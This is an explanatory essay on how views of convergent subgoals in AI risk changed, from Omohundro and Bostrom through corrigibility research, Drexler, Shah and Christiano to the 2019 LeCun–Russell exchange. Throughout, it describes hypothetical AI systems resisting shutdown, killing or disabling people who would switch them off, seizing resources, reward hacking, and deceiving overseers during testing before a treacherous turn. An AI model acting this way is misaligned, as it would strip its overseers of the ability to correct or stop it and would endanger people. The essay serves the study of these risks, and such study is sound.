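# Convergent Subgoals and AI Risk: How Researchers' Views of the Central Danger Changed

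## What are convergent subgoals, and why were they once the central concern?

A convergent subgoal is an intermediate aim that helps with many different final goals. Staying in operation is the usual example; gaining money, computing power or raw materials is another. The idea underlies an argument about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that took its standard form around 2008: almost any capable machine with a goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its builders had asked it to do, and a sufficiently capable one might do so at humanity's expense. For some years, a small group of writers gave this as their main reason for thinking advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. From about 2016, some researchers came to doubt the argument, narrow it, or put other dangers ahead of it, while others still considered it the central concern.

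### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, offered tax returns as an everyday example. A nurse saving for a house and a painter who lives for painting have different final goals, but both file their returns because failing to file causes trouble that would interfere with either goal. Neither wants to file for its own sake. They share the subgoal because of their shared circumstances, and they would no longer have it if the tax office didn't exist.

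The standard AI example is a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can. It can't win any games once it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a fear of death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who did more than anyone to launch the argument, reduced it to this example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He remarked that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the point to friends, but that some people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

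### The two theses

The argument assumes that a very intelligent machine might have a goal that people would find pointless or harmful. Bostrom supports this assumption with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, with no moral component. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

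One objection is that a wise enough being would see what is good and act on it. Bostrom replies that even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved by them, a system might plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't guarantee that engineers could instil a particular goal if they tried. When they fail, the result is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

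Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An outsider could therefore guess at some of an agent's subgoals without knowing its final goal, even if that goal could be almost anything.

That formulation already runs two claims together, and the case for catastrophe needs one more. They can be named as follows.

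- The usefulness claim: certain subgoals are useful for most final goals. This is a claim about means and ends, and it could be true even if no machine ever acted on it.
- The pursuit claim: capable agents will tend to pursue those subgoals. This is a prediction about behaviour. It fits consequentialist agents, which choose actions by comparing expected outcomes with their goals, and it fails where a rule or a competing goal outweighs the advantage.
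- The disempowerment claim: capable agents will pursue those subgoals far enough to take control of the future away from humanity. This requires an opportunity to win, and a goal that always leaves some use for more.

Money illustrates how much the claims differ. It is useful for nearly every human purpose, and most people seek some of it, but very few try to take everyone else's. Much of the later dispute concerns power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. A system may seek power as a means to another goal, as the chess robot does, or for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis covers only the first kind.

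### How the early writers built the case

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, opened the modern discussion. Omohundro called the subgoals "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He began with self-improvement, arguing that a system with a goal gains by improving its own algorithms because a better algorithm helps it pursue that goal for the rest of its existence. To do this safely, it needs a model of how it works and a clear statement of its goals, because a careless change could make its future self pursue different goals.

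The next step comes from economics. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would drive in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Other agents can exploit these inconsistencies, and a system that inspects its own design has a motive to remove them before that happens. Omohundro argued that, in the limit, the system would behave like the rational agent of economic theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

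The familiar subgoals then follow. The system protects its utility function, because a future self with different goals would not serve its present ones. It also protects itself and the internal measurements it uses to judge how well it is doing. It acquires space, time, energy and matter, and tries to use them efficiently. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described how the chess robot would break into computers for processing power and rob banks to pay for chess tutors. If the robot expects the engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it gains by killing him, because its utility function concerns only chess and does not penalize murder. Omohundro proposed building in cooperative goals and developing laws and means of enforcement for machines, similar to those that restrain people.

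Omohundro claimed that "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system" would pursue these subgoals, whether engineers had built it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He listed unusual cases in which a system would rewrite its own goals, for instance by coming to value retaliation for its own sake so that others would be afraid to harm it. But applying the claim to all these designs depends heavily on his argument that self-improvement would remove every inconsistency in a system. Bostrom accepted the broad idea but doubted that argument. He wrote that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding somewhat incoherent beliefs, and may save effort by not correcting them.

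Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, made convergent subgoals part of a wider theory. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), his summary of MIRI's outlook, includes orthogonality and convergent subgoals among its five theses. A third thesis predicts an intelligence explosion, in which a smart enough AI could improve its own thinking, or buy or steal computing time, and reinvest the gains until it reached a very high level. The other two are that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex because even an idealised description of what people want would take a great deal of information, and a machine with a randomly chosen goal would not match it by luck. They are fragile because getting 90 per cent of them right does not necessarily secure 90 per cent of the value, just as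 dialling nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you meant to call.

Yudkowsky concluded that programming a self-improving machine with a collection of good-sounding aims would end badly. A machine told to make people happy, for example, would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. He also thought a safe self-improving AI would take considerably more work than an unsafe one, so basic research should start early and a careful project would need some advantage over careless competitors.

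Within this scheme, convergence explains why a wrong goal would be dangerous rather than merely useless. Yudkowsky gave no full list of subgoals. His example is matter and energy, which an AI needs whether it wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings or with paperclips. Humans are made of atoms that it could use for something else, so it can threaten them without disliking them. But he added that since almost any goal is possible, an AI that cares about people is possible too, and that AI would not take them apart for their atoms.

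Bostrom's 2012 paper gives the fullest list of convergent subgoals, and it is more hedged than its reputation suggests. He names five and gives conditions under which each one weakens or disappears.

| Subgoal in Bostrom | Why it helps with most goals | A limit he grants | Nearest drive in Omohundro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve one particular copy | Self-protection |
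| Goal-content integrity (keeping final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | An agent may change its goals to win the trust of others | Protecting the utility function |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning produces better decisions | Access to reliable experts can make an agent's own knowledge unnecessary | Self-improvement |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | Development may cost more than it returns | Efficient use of resources |
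| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | Expansion may not pay without cheap technology, or against equal rivals | Resource acquisition |

Resource acquisition is the most important subgoal for the argument that follows, since a machine that sought only modest resources would pose a modest threat. Bostrom gives two reasons to think that a machine's demand for resources would not level off. First, with mature technology, a machine would need to launch only one self-copying probe to expand through space, so even a small benefit would justify doing so. Second, even a machine with a limited goal could find uses for more resources. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, use further resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the machine continues as long as it has nothing better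 to do and checking doesn't interfere with anything that matters to it.

These reasons apply most clearly to what Bostrom calls a singleton, here a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals or opposition. He says that competition among comparably powerful agents complicates the picture in ways that nobody then understood well. He also grants that an agent might sometimes best achieve its own ends by promoting human welfare. He worries that the situation could then change, for example if a machine that calculates decimals of pi predicts that it could calculate more of them in a world without people.

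The paperclip maximiser, which both Yudkowsky and Bostrom had used in 2003, became the emblem of all this. The machine's sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and as its power grows it deceives people, collects resources and turns whatever matter it can reach into paperclips. Bostrom did not put it forward as a forecast. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, he meant it to expose the habit of imagining a superintelligence as a particularly clever human mathematician. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had suggested a similar case, in which a machine that is trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. (An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026.)

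### From two theses to a default of doom

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats the five subgoals in its seventh chapter and puts them to work in the eighth, "Is the default outcome doom?". He did not set the argument out formally. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), reconstructed it roughly like this:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it shape the future of life on Earth.
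2. Its final goals could easily have nothing to do with human welfare. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Whatever those goals are, it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. Human beings consist of useful matter, and they depend on many other resources around them.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

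This argument relies on the decisive lead in two ways. The lead lets the machine ignore human resistance, and it removes the rivals that would, on Bostrom's own account, complicate the reasons for expansion. Without the lead, the two theses still support some conflict of interest between people and misaligned machines, but showing that this conflict leads to extinction requires a different argument. The reconstructed conclusion is also about what a superintelligence *could* do. Calling doom the default outcome requires estimates of how likely each step is, which the theses do not provide.

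Bostrom extended the convergence thesis to argue that testing a machine before release may not reveal whether it is friendly. Good behaviour during testing is itself a convergent subgoal, because friendly and unfriendly machines alike benefit from being released. An unfriendly machine would cooperate while it was weak and strike once people could no longer stop it. He called this the treacherous turn. Later writers discuss much the same possibility as scheming, which means pretending to be aligned in order to pursue hidden goals later.

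An AI can make the treacherous turn without planning it in advance. A passage from the book, available as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, it can do this only by being useful and charming. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

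Danaher thought this answer had a drawback. If a dangerous machine would behave exactly like a safe one until it was too late, no amount of good behaviour could rule out the danger, and such a machine might already exist without anyone knowing. He suspected that Bostrom, if pressed, would accept that a long record of harmless conduct lowers the estimated risk, but he did not find that qualification in the chapter.

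### How central was it?

Convergence is central to all of these texts because it links a mistaken goal to a danger for everyone. The philosopher Gregor Betz included both theses among the premises when he mapped the book's main argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017). But the case never rested on convergence alone. Yudkowsky also needed the complexity and fragility of human values to explain why builders would get the goal wrong, and Bostrom needed a rapid rise to superintelligence and a decisive lead to explain why nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Someone who rejects one of these other claims changes the overall case for AI risk but may not have changed their mind about convergent subgoals.

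The field never reached a consensus that convergent subgoals would make AI dangerous. The idea's proponents were a small group: Omohundro, MIRI, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Others rejected it from the start, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) lists several of them. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethics, because cooperation and trade are convergent subgoals too. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar point in 2007. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Steven Pinker saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values.

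Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to answer the critics with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into *n* regions and let the agent's utility be a sum, *U* = *U*₁ + … + *U*ₙ, in which each term depends on the final state of one region. The agent is indifferent to region *i* if *U*ᵢ is constant. Resources make further actions possible and never remove any. If a plan leaves an indifferent region untouched, and the agent could strip that region for at least as many resources as the stripping uses, then adding the stripping to the plan cannot lower *U*. It raises *U* if the extra resources allow something better elsewhere. The agent's indifference to a region therefore does not protect the people who live there. The agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than force would.

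They conceded that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's point obvious. The model makes the usefulness claim precise and answers Tipler, at least for agents of the type described. However, the pursuit claim is true by definition in the model, because its agent always carries out the best feasible plan. Whether real machines resemble such an agent is a separate question, which also arises for Alex Turner's later theorems about optimal behaviour.

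### Machines that accept correction

An off switch is a weak safeguard if a capable machine has a reason to resist shutdown, so researchers tried to design machines without that reason. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, then at Bostrom's institute, imagined a guard with a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Because this gives the AI a motive to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, Armstrong proposed instead to make the AI indifferent to its own destruction.

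In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this into a research problem. They started from Omohundro and Bostrom's claim that a rational agent will, by default, preserve its goals and so resist attempts to change them. A corrigible system tolerates or assists correction. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it does not deceive or manipulate them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it does not build new systems that lack these qualities.

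Soares and colleagues studied shutdown because it is a simple case of the difficulty. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that leaves the button alone can expect 5 + *c*/2. If it can jam the button by reducing the value of its work to 9, it gets 9 for certain, which is better whenever *c* is below 8. If the same reduction instead lets it alarm its programmers enough to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, it can expect 0.9 + 0.9*c*, which is better than leaving the button alone whenever *c* is above 10.25. They proved in general that the agent has an incentive to resist shutdown if the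 payoff is too low and to provoke it if the payoff is too high.

Setting *c* equal to the value of ordinary work removes both motives in this example. This is Armstrong's indifference again, and it does not meet every requirement of corrigibility. *Human Control* (2023) explains that an indifferent agent might not maintain equipment that matters only during shutdown, and might create other agents that resist correction. It also reports that no algorithm had yet given a system a reason to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

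Soares and colleagues thought penalties for deception were no better. An agent that still gained by misleading its programmers would search for ways to do so that the penalty did not define as deception. They thought it was a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search would probably fail.

A group at Berkeley tried making the robot uncertain about what people want instead. One of its members, Stuart Russell, had summed up the self-preservation argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to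 her and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows her own interests and lets only good plans go ahead, waiting is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch, because her decision gives it information about whether the plan is good for her.

The result weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *The Veto Variable* (2026) highlights another condition from the same work. If the robot can get the information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Soares and colleagues had identified a related gap a year before that work. A machine unsure how best to maximise people's inner satisfaction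 might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

The convergence argument clearly influenced this work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents three ways to counter self-preservation drives: indifference, uncertainty, and building agents that act as though shutdown would never happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the 2015 results to a broad class of decision problems and proposes separate, strictly ranked objectives in which safety comes before the task. These results come from models that assume an agent maximises expected reward or utility. They show what such an agent would have reason to do, but they are not evidence that machines do resist shutdown.

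### Four ways to move away from the argument

Researchers who no longer treat convergent subgoals as the central danger may have changed their minds in very different ways, or may not have changed them at all.

Some people deny the thesis, arguing that capable machines will not tend to seek survival or resources unless someone builds them to, or that the whole idea of a goal-driven machine is confused. Examples include Pinker's early objections and *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University.

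Others limit it to certain kinds of agent. They might accept it for a system that plans far ahead towards an open-ended goal, but not for one that imitates human writing or carries out short tasks. Proponents recognised such limits early on. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that relatively specific goals will restrict an AI's growth and power. How much it matters to limit the claim to certain agents depends on which kind of system developers build.

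One can also accept Bostrom's thesis and rank other dangers higher. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any machine escapes human control. He adds that people who find a rogue machine implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole risk for that reason.

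In the last case, the researcher's beliefs have not changed. Someone may work on reward hacking simply because they can measure it in existing models, while they have no superintelligence with a decisive lead to experiment on. Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Counting papers by topic can't distinguish this researcher from one who has rejected the thesis, but comparing the same person's earlier and later statements sometimes can.

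## Why did the case for AI risk broaden between 2016 and 2020?

The field grew quickly after Bostrom's book appeared, and many of the researchers who joined from machine learning wanted problems they could test on working software. Others reread the older argument closely and found that its proponents had assumed some steps without defending them. By 2020 the published case for concern included accidents, misuse, war and a slow loss of human influence, as well as a superintelligence that seizes resources to reach its goal.

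### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems they thought were ready for experiments. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process, or make some other mistake in building the system. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each kind with a robot that cleans an office.

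| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone because it can't ask about every object |
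| The objective is right but the learning process is flawed | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but the learning process is flawed | Distributional shift | Apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

None of these failures requires a superintelligence or a machine that seeks power. Amodei and colleagues observed that public discussion had concentrated on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. But they expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous. A person can ignore a bad recommendation, but may not be able to correct a machine that directly controls an industrial process.

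"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses convergent subgoals only as part of the problem of side effects. One of its suggestions is to penalise an agent for having influence over its surroundings, even if it never uses that influence. The paper considers measuring influence by empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state. Roughly, this is how precisely the agent can choose among futures, measured in bits. An agent locked in a small room would have more empowerment if it had the key. However, an agent that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the electricity to a million houses. A penalty on empowerment might also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later. The paper has only one sentence on machines that resist shutdown, and refers readers to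 other work.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* changed what people worked on but gave no reason to think the older argument about convergent subgoals was false. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still described its classification of problems as commonly cited. The later paper compared three of those problems with real cases to find aspects that the definitions missed.

### Shah on coherence and goals

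Omohundro argued that self-improving systems end up maximising expected utility. Many readers concluded from this that any sufficiently intelligent machine would pursue some goal, and so would have the convergent subgoals. In 2018 Rohin Shah, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that this conclusion does not follow.

In his proof, he defines a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) for any system, where *h* is everything that has happened to the system so far and *a* is its next action. *U* equals 1 if *a* is what the system would do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system earns 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would earn less, so it maximises *U* perfectly whatever it does. The construction works for a robot that twitches at random because a random number generator controls its motors. The robot satisfies the formal definition of a utility maximiser, yet it has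 no goal in the ordinary sense.

The same reasoning defends Omohundro's traveller, whose circular preferences about cities keep her driving without getting her anywhere. If her preferences concern whole journeys and not just destinations, she may like driving in circles. She is irrational only if we assume that she cares where she ends up. An argument that coherent machines will have convergent subgoals needs the same assumption about the machines.

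The twitching robot doesn't *want* to twitch. A superintelligence that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have reason to prevent its own breakdown and gather resources, just like the paperclip maximiser. The twitching robot has no such reason, because if it breaks, the constructed utility function gives the top score to breaking at that moment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model doesn't apply to it either, because their result depends on extra resources letting the agent achieve something it values more.

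Shah also asked readers to imagine a world without uncertainty. In that world, the von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility theorem requires little more than a consistent ranking, so an agent that chooses A over B and B over C must also choose A over C. This does not imply that a machine will take over the world, because the danger depends on which outcomes the machine ranks highly, which the theorem does not specify.

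Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, and he did not claim that the case for AI risk was wrong. People have goals and want machines to help achieve them. A machine that searches for actions with good results can also find methods that no human had considered, as the Go program AlphaGo did with move 37. These are reasons to expect developers to build such systems, but developers could look for alternatives. Shah imagined one, an assistant that receives a new task from a person every morning and never plans beyond the end of the day, although he doubted that very powerful planning would be safe even for a day.

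Defenders of the older argument replied that it had always been about agents that care about outcomes. They said that training that grades results would eliminate strategies that go round in circles, so the twitching robot was irrelevant to the machines anyone would build. This reply is reasonable and supplies the premise that Shah said was missing, but whether that premise is true depends on how developers train their systems. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defended a weaker link between coherence and goals in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that coherence at least creates pressure toward goal-directed behavior, since a system with partly inconsistent preferences can do better by its own standards if it resolves the inconsistencies.

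When Shah made the argument, he doubted that deep reinforcement learning alone would lead to very capable general systems. As he later came to think this more likely, he also began to expect that powerful systems would have goals. He still thought his original point was correct.

The discussion of his argument also raised a problem with Omohundro's favourite example, the chess program. Chess programs had become far better than any human, but nobody had seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power. One answer was that a chess program searches only through chess moves. Its designers gave it an imaginary world with a board and pieces but no off switch. On this view, the pursuit claim, that capable agents will tend to pursue convergent subgoals, depends on both how well a system plans and whether it reasons about the world it runs in.

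### Drexler's bounded services

If intelligence doesn't require goals of the dangerous kind, advanced AI might not be an agent at all. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this possibility at Bostrom's institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that AI would advance as a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a book or designing a part. AI research also consists of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece, and better tools will then help produce better tools. Progress accelerates, as Yudkowsky expected it would with a self-improving machine, but no single machine has to rewrite itself. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides for a January workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler equated general intelligence with the automated development of new services.

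Drexler used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against the instrumental convergence thesis. If orthogonality holds, a superintelligent system can have a small goal, such as translating one sentence. Gathering resources or protecting itself for the long term would not help with that task and would waste computing power. Developers who optimise the system for speed and cost will therefore tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler thought Bostrom had qualified his claims carefully and that others had applied them too broadly. In his reading, convergent subgoals apply to goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, while nearly all practical tasks have natural limits.

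Drexler's services have a deadline and a budget, because a customer who orders a translation wants it soon and at a reasonable price. Bostrom's machine that must make exactly 32 paperclips has neither, so it is not a real counterexample, even though it goes on counting them forever. The real disagreement between Drexler and Bostrom is over whether developers will keep to tasks like translation.

Drexler argued that people would have little reason to build a self-modifying general agent, because a full range of AI services could do everything it could, and people could keep the strategic decisions for themselves. Strategic decisions usually leave time to consider advice, though tactical decisions on a battlefield may happen too fast for human judgement. But Shah's work suggests that people may do best by delegating most decisions to a machine much more intelligent than they are, and that competitors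 who delegate more may do better still. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a post on the blog of AI safety writer Richard Ngo, called Drexler's ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions.

Drexler saw dangers in the world he described. Automated research could bring powerful tools to criminals and armies sooner than expected. He gave the example of a reinforcement learning system with access to the internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make them fall. He also expected something like the convergent subgoals to appear across the economy as a whole, where software survives by being useful and firms compete for resources. He compared this to the growth of an ecosystem, which can be explained without giving the ecosystem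 a will. Human organisations might also pursue those subgoals eagerly with the help of AI services. In that case power-seeking would remain a danger, but it would come from the people and institutions using the machines.

### Why a sudden jump mattered

Several writers noticed in 2019 that people now gave quite different reasons for the same worry. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, published that January, Ngo separated six of them:

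1. A machine that maximises a simple objective would be dangerous.
2. Even developers who knew which goal they wanted might fail to give it to a machine.
3. Developers might reach human-level AI with existing methods, before anyone knows how to align the result.
4. Human values might themselves become unreliable in the strange situations that AI creates.
5. People could misuse AI.
6. A technology with such large effects deserves care, whatever the particular danger.

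Only the first is the classic argument from convergent subgoals, although the second and third may draw on it. Ngo saw the variety of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He warned that when a field keeps its conclusion but changes its reasons, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. He also acknowledged that a complicated subject might naturally produce many lines of thought.

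In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski, who had worked on the question at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined what the newer arguments had dropped. He identified three features of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom attributes the danger to a failure of alignment, assumes that superintelligence will probably emerge through a sudden jump in one system's capabilities, and concludes that an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, is likely.

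This argument depends heavily on a sudden jump in capability. To gain a decisive lead, a machine must be far ahead of all other machines as well as people. If progress is gradual, the best system will have rivals almost as capable, and some of those rivals may be working for humans. Gradual progress also allows developers to learn by trial and error, because weaker systems would show the same faults on a smaller scale. The treacherous turn would be harder to carry out too, because less capable systems would presumably try to deceive their developers first and fail, or would reveal their bad goals before working out that they should hide them.

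A machine can have strong reasons to seek resources and still be unable to take them from everyone else. Dropping the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability therefore doesn't affect the claim that resources are useful for most goals, but it weakens the claim that a machine seeking them would take control of the future.

Readers of Adamczewski doubted that gradual progress alone would make people safe. One pointed out that an early system with a visible fault may still be useful, so its owners may keep using it instead of solving a difficult technical problem. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, during which some countries ban the research and others speed it up in the hope that better systems will help with alignment. A third observed that even an improbable jump can be worth preparing for if the consequences would be bad enough. These replies make slow progress look less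 reassuring, but they depend on assumptions about how companies and governments behave, and the older argument needed very few of those.

Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace had given up the jump and kept the focus on alignment. In their version, misaligned systems spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their hold on the future. He thought they left open whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. He also discussed three risks that do not involve alignment:

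- Misuse: people could use AI to do harm.
- War: AI could make war between great powers more likely.
- Value erosion: competition could push people to give up things they care about in order to keep up.

None of these depends crucially on a jump, and Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale. They also don't require a machine with convergent subgoals, since an obedient one would be enough. He noted that nobody had worked out the newer arguments in as much detail as Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which argument motivated a given researcher.

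That uncertainty makes it hard to say how many people had changed their minds. One of his readers suggested that people who worried mainly about misuse already existed in 2010 and had since joined the community that discussed AI risk. In another online discussion from the period, a sceptic said that many participants had stopped assuming that an advanced AI would maximise a utility function or put improving its own intelligence first. Someone else replied that he couldn't remember anyone dismissing convergent subgoals. He thought researchers had moved on partly because work on the old problems had produced little and partly because new, well-funded organisations needed tangible results. Neither had counted how many people held these views, but their exchange suggests that published arguments can change much more than beliefs do.

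### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, gave the most influential account of a catastrophe without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described in two parts how he thought failure would probably happen, which differed from the familiar picture of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overwhelms humanity.

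The first part of Christiano's argument starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than the number of crimes. Institutions already pursue measured numbers at the expense of their real goals, but human judgement corrects some of the errors. As AI systems get better at raising the numbers and run more of the economy, people find it harder to understand what is happening or to change it. Profits and approval ratings may look excellent throughout. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it anticipates the idea of gradual disempowerment that writers developed in 2025.

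This scenario requires only AI systems that are very good at pursuing slightly wrong targets and a society that comes to depend on them. None of the systems has to seek power. Some readers saw it as a peaceful alternative to the older scenario. Others objected that if armies also run on AI, the systems that end up in control of society will control its weapons too, and humans who try to reverse the process may be unable to.

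The second part concerns what training may produce by accident. Training searches through an enormous number of possible policies, or rules of action, and keeps those that score well. Some of these may try to expand their own influence. Such a policy will do its assigned work well while developers are watching, because good performance gets it copied, deployed and trusted. Christiano compared the process to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which also favour whatever spreads. He expected influence-seeking systems to cooperate until some shock, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, gave them better prospects outside human control. Many automated systems might then fail people at about the same time.

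This half of *What failure looks like* still relies on convergent subgoals. Christiano thought influence-seeking might be common among possible policies because many different goals lead to it, while the goal the developers intended is a much smaller target. This applies Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis to the policies that training produces. The good behaviour under observation is the treacherous turn, carried out by many systems. But Christiano's route to disaster requires neither a single machine with a decisive lead nor an engineer who writes down the wrong goal.

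Christiano also made the argument depend on how often training produces influence-seeking policies, a question that experiments might answer. If it rarely does, the argument in the second half of *What failure looks like* fails, but the scenario in the first half can still happen. Someone who prefers *What failure looks like* to *Superintelligence* may therefore have abandoned the argument from convergent subgoals, or may hold a more modern form of it, depending on which half they find convincing.

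### The argument of September 2019

Outside the small field of AI safety, some of the best-known AI scientists rejected the pursuit claim altogether. On 26 September 2019, *Scientific American* published "Don't Fear the Terminator" by Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that humans seek dominance because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI never evolved that way. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where a long argument followed.

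Stuart Russell answered with a version of his coffee example. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot does nothing, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If it presses a button that disables the person, which it can do without penalty, it succeeds with probability 1. It therefore does best by pressing the button whenever *p* is greater than zero, and it needs no emotions or survival instinct to find this solution. Russell considered this a simple mathematical observation.

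Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point. Bengio later became one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI systems that resist human control. LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to survive, and anyone can turn it off. He thought it would be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. If the machine misbehaved unexpectedly, he said, engineers could add new terms to its objective, and people could also build a second machine solely to stop the first. Zador, LeCun's co-author, sided with him.

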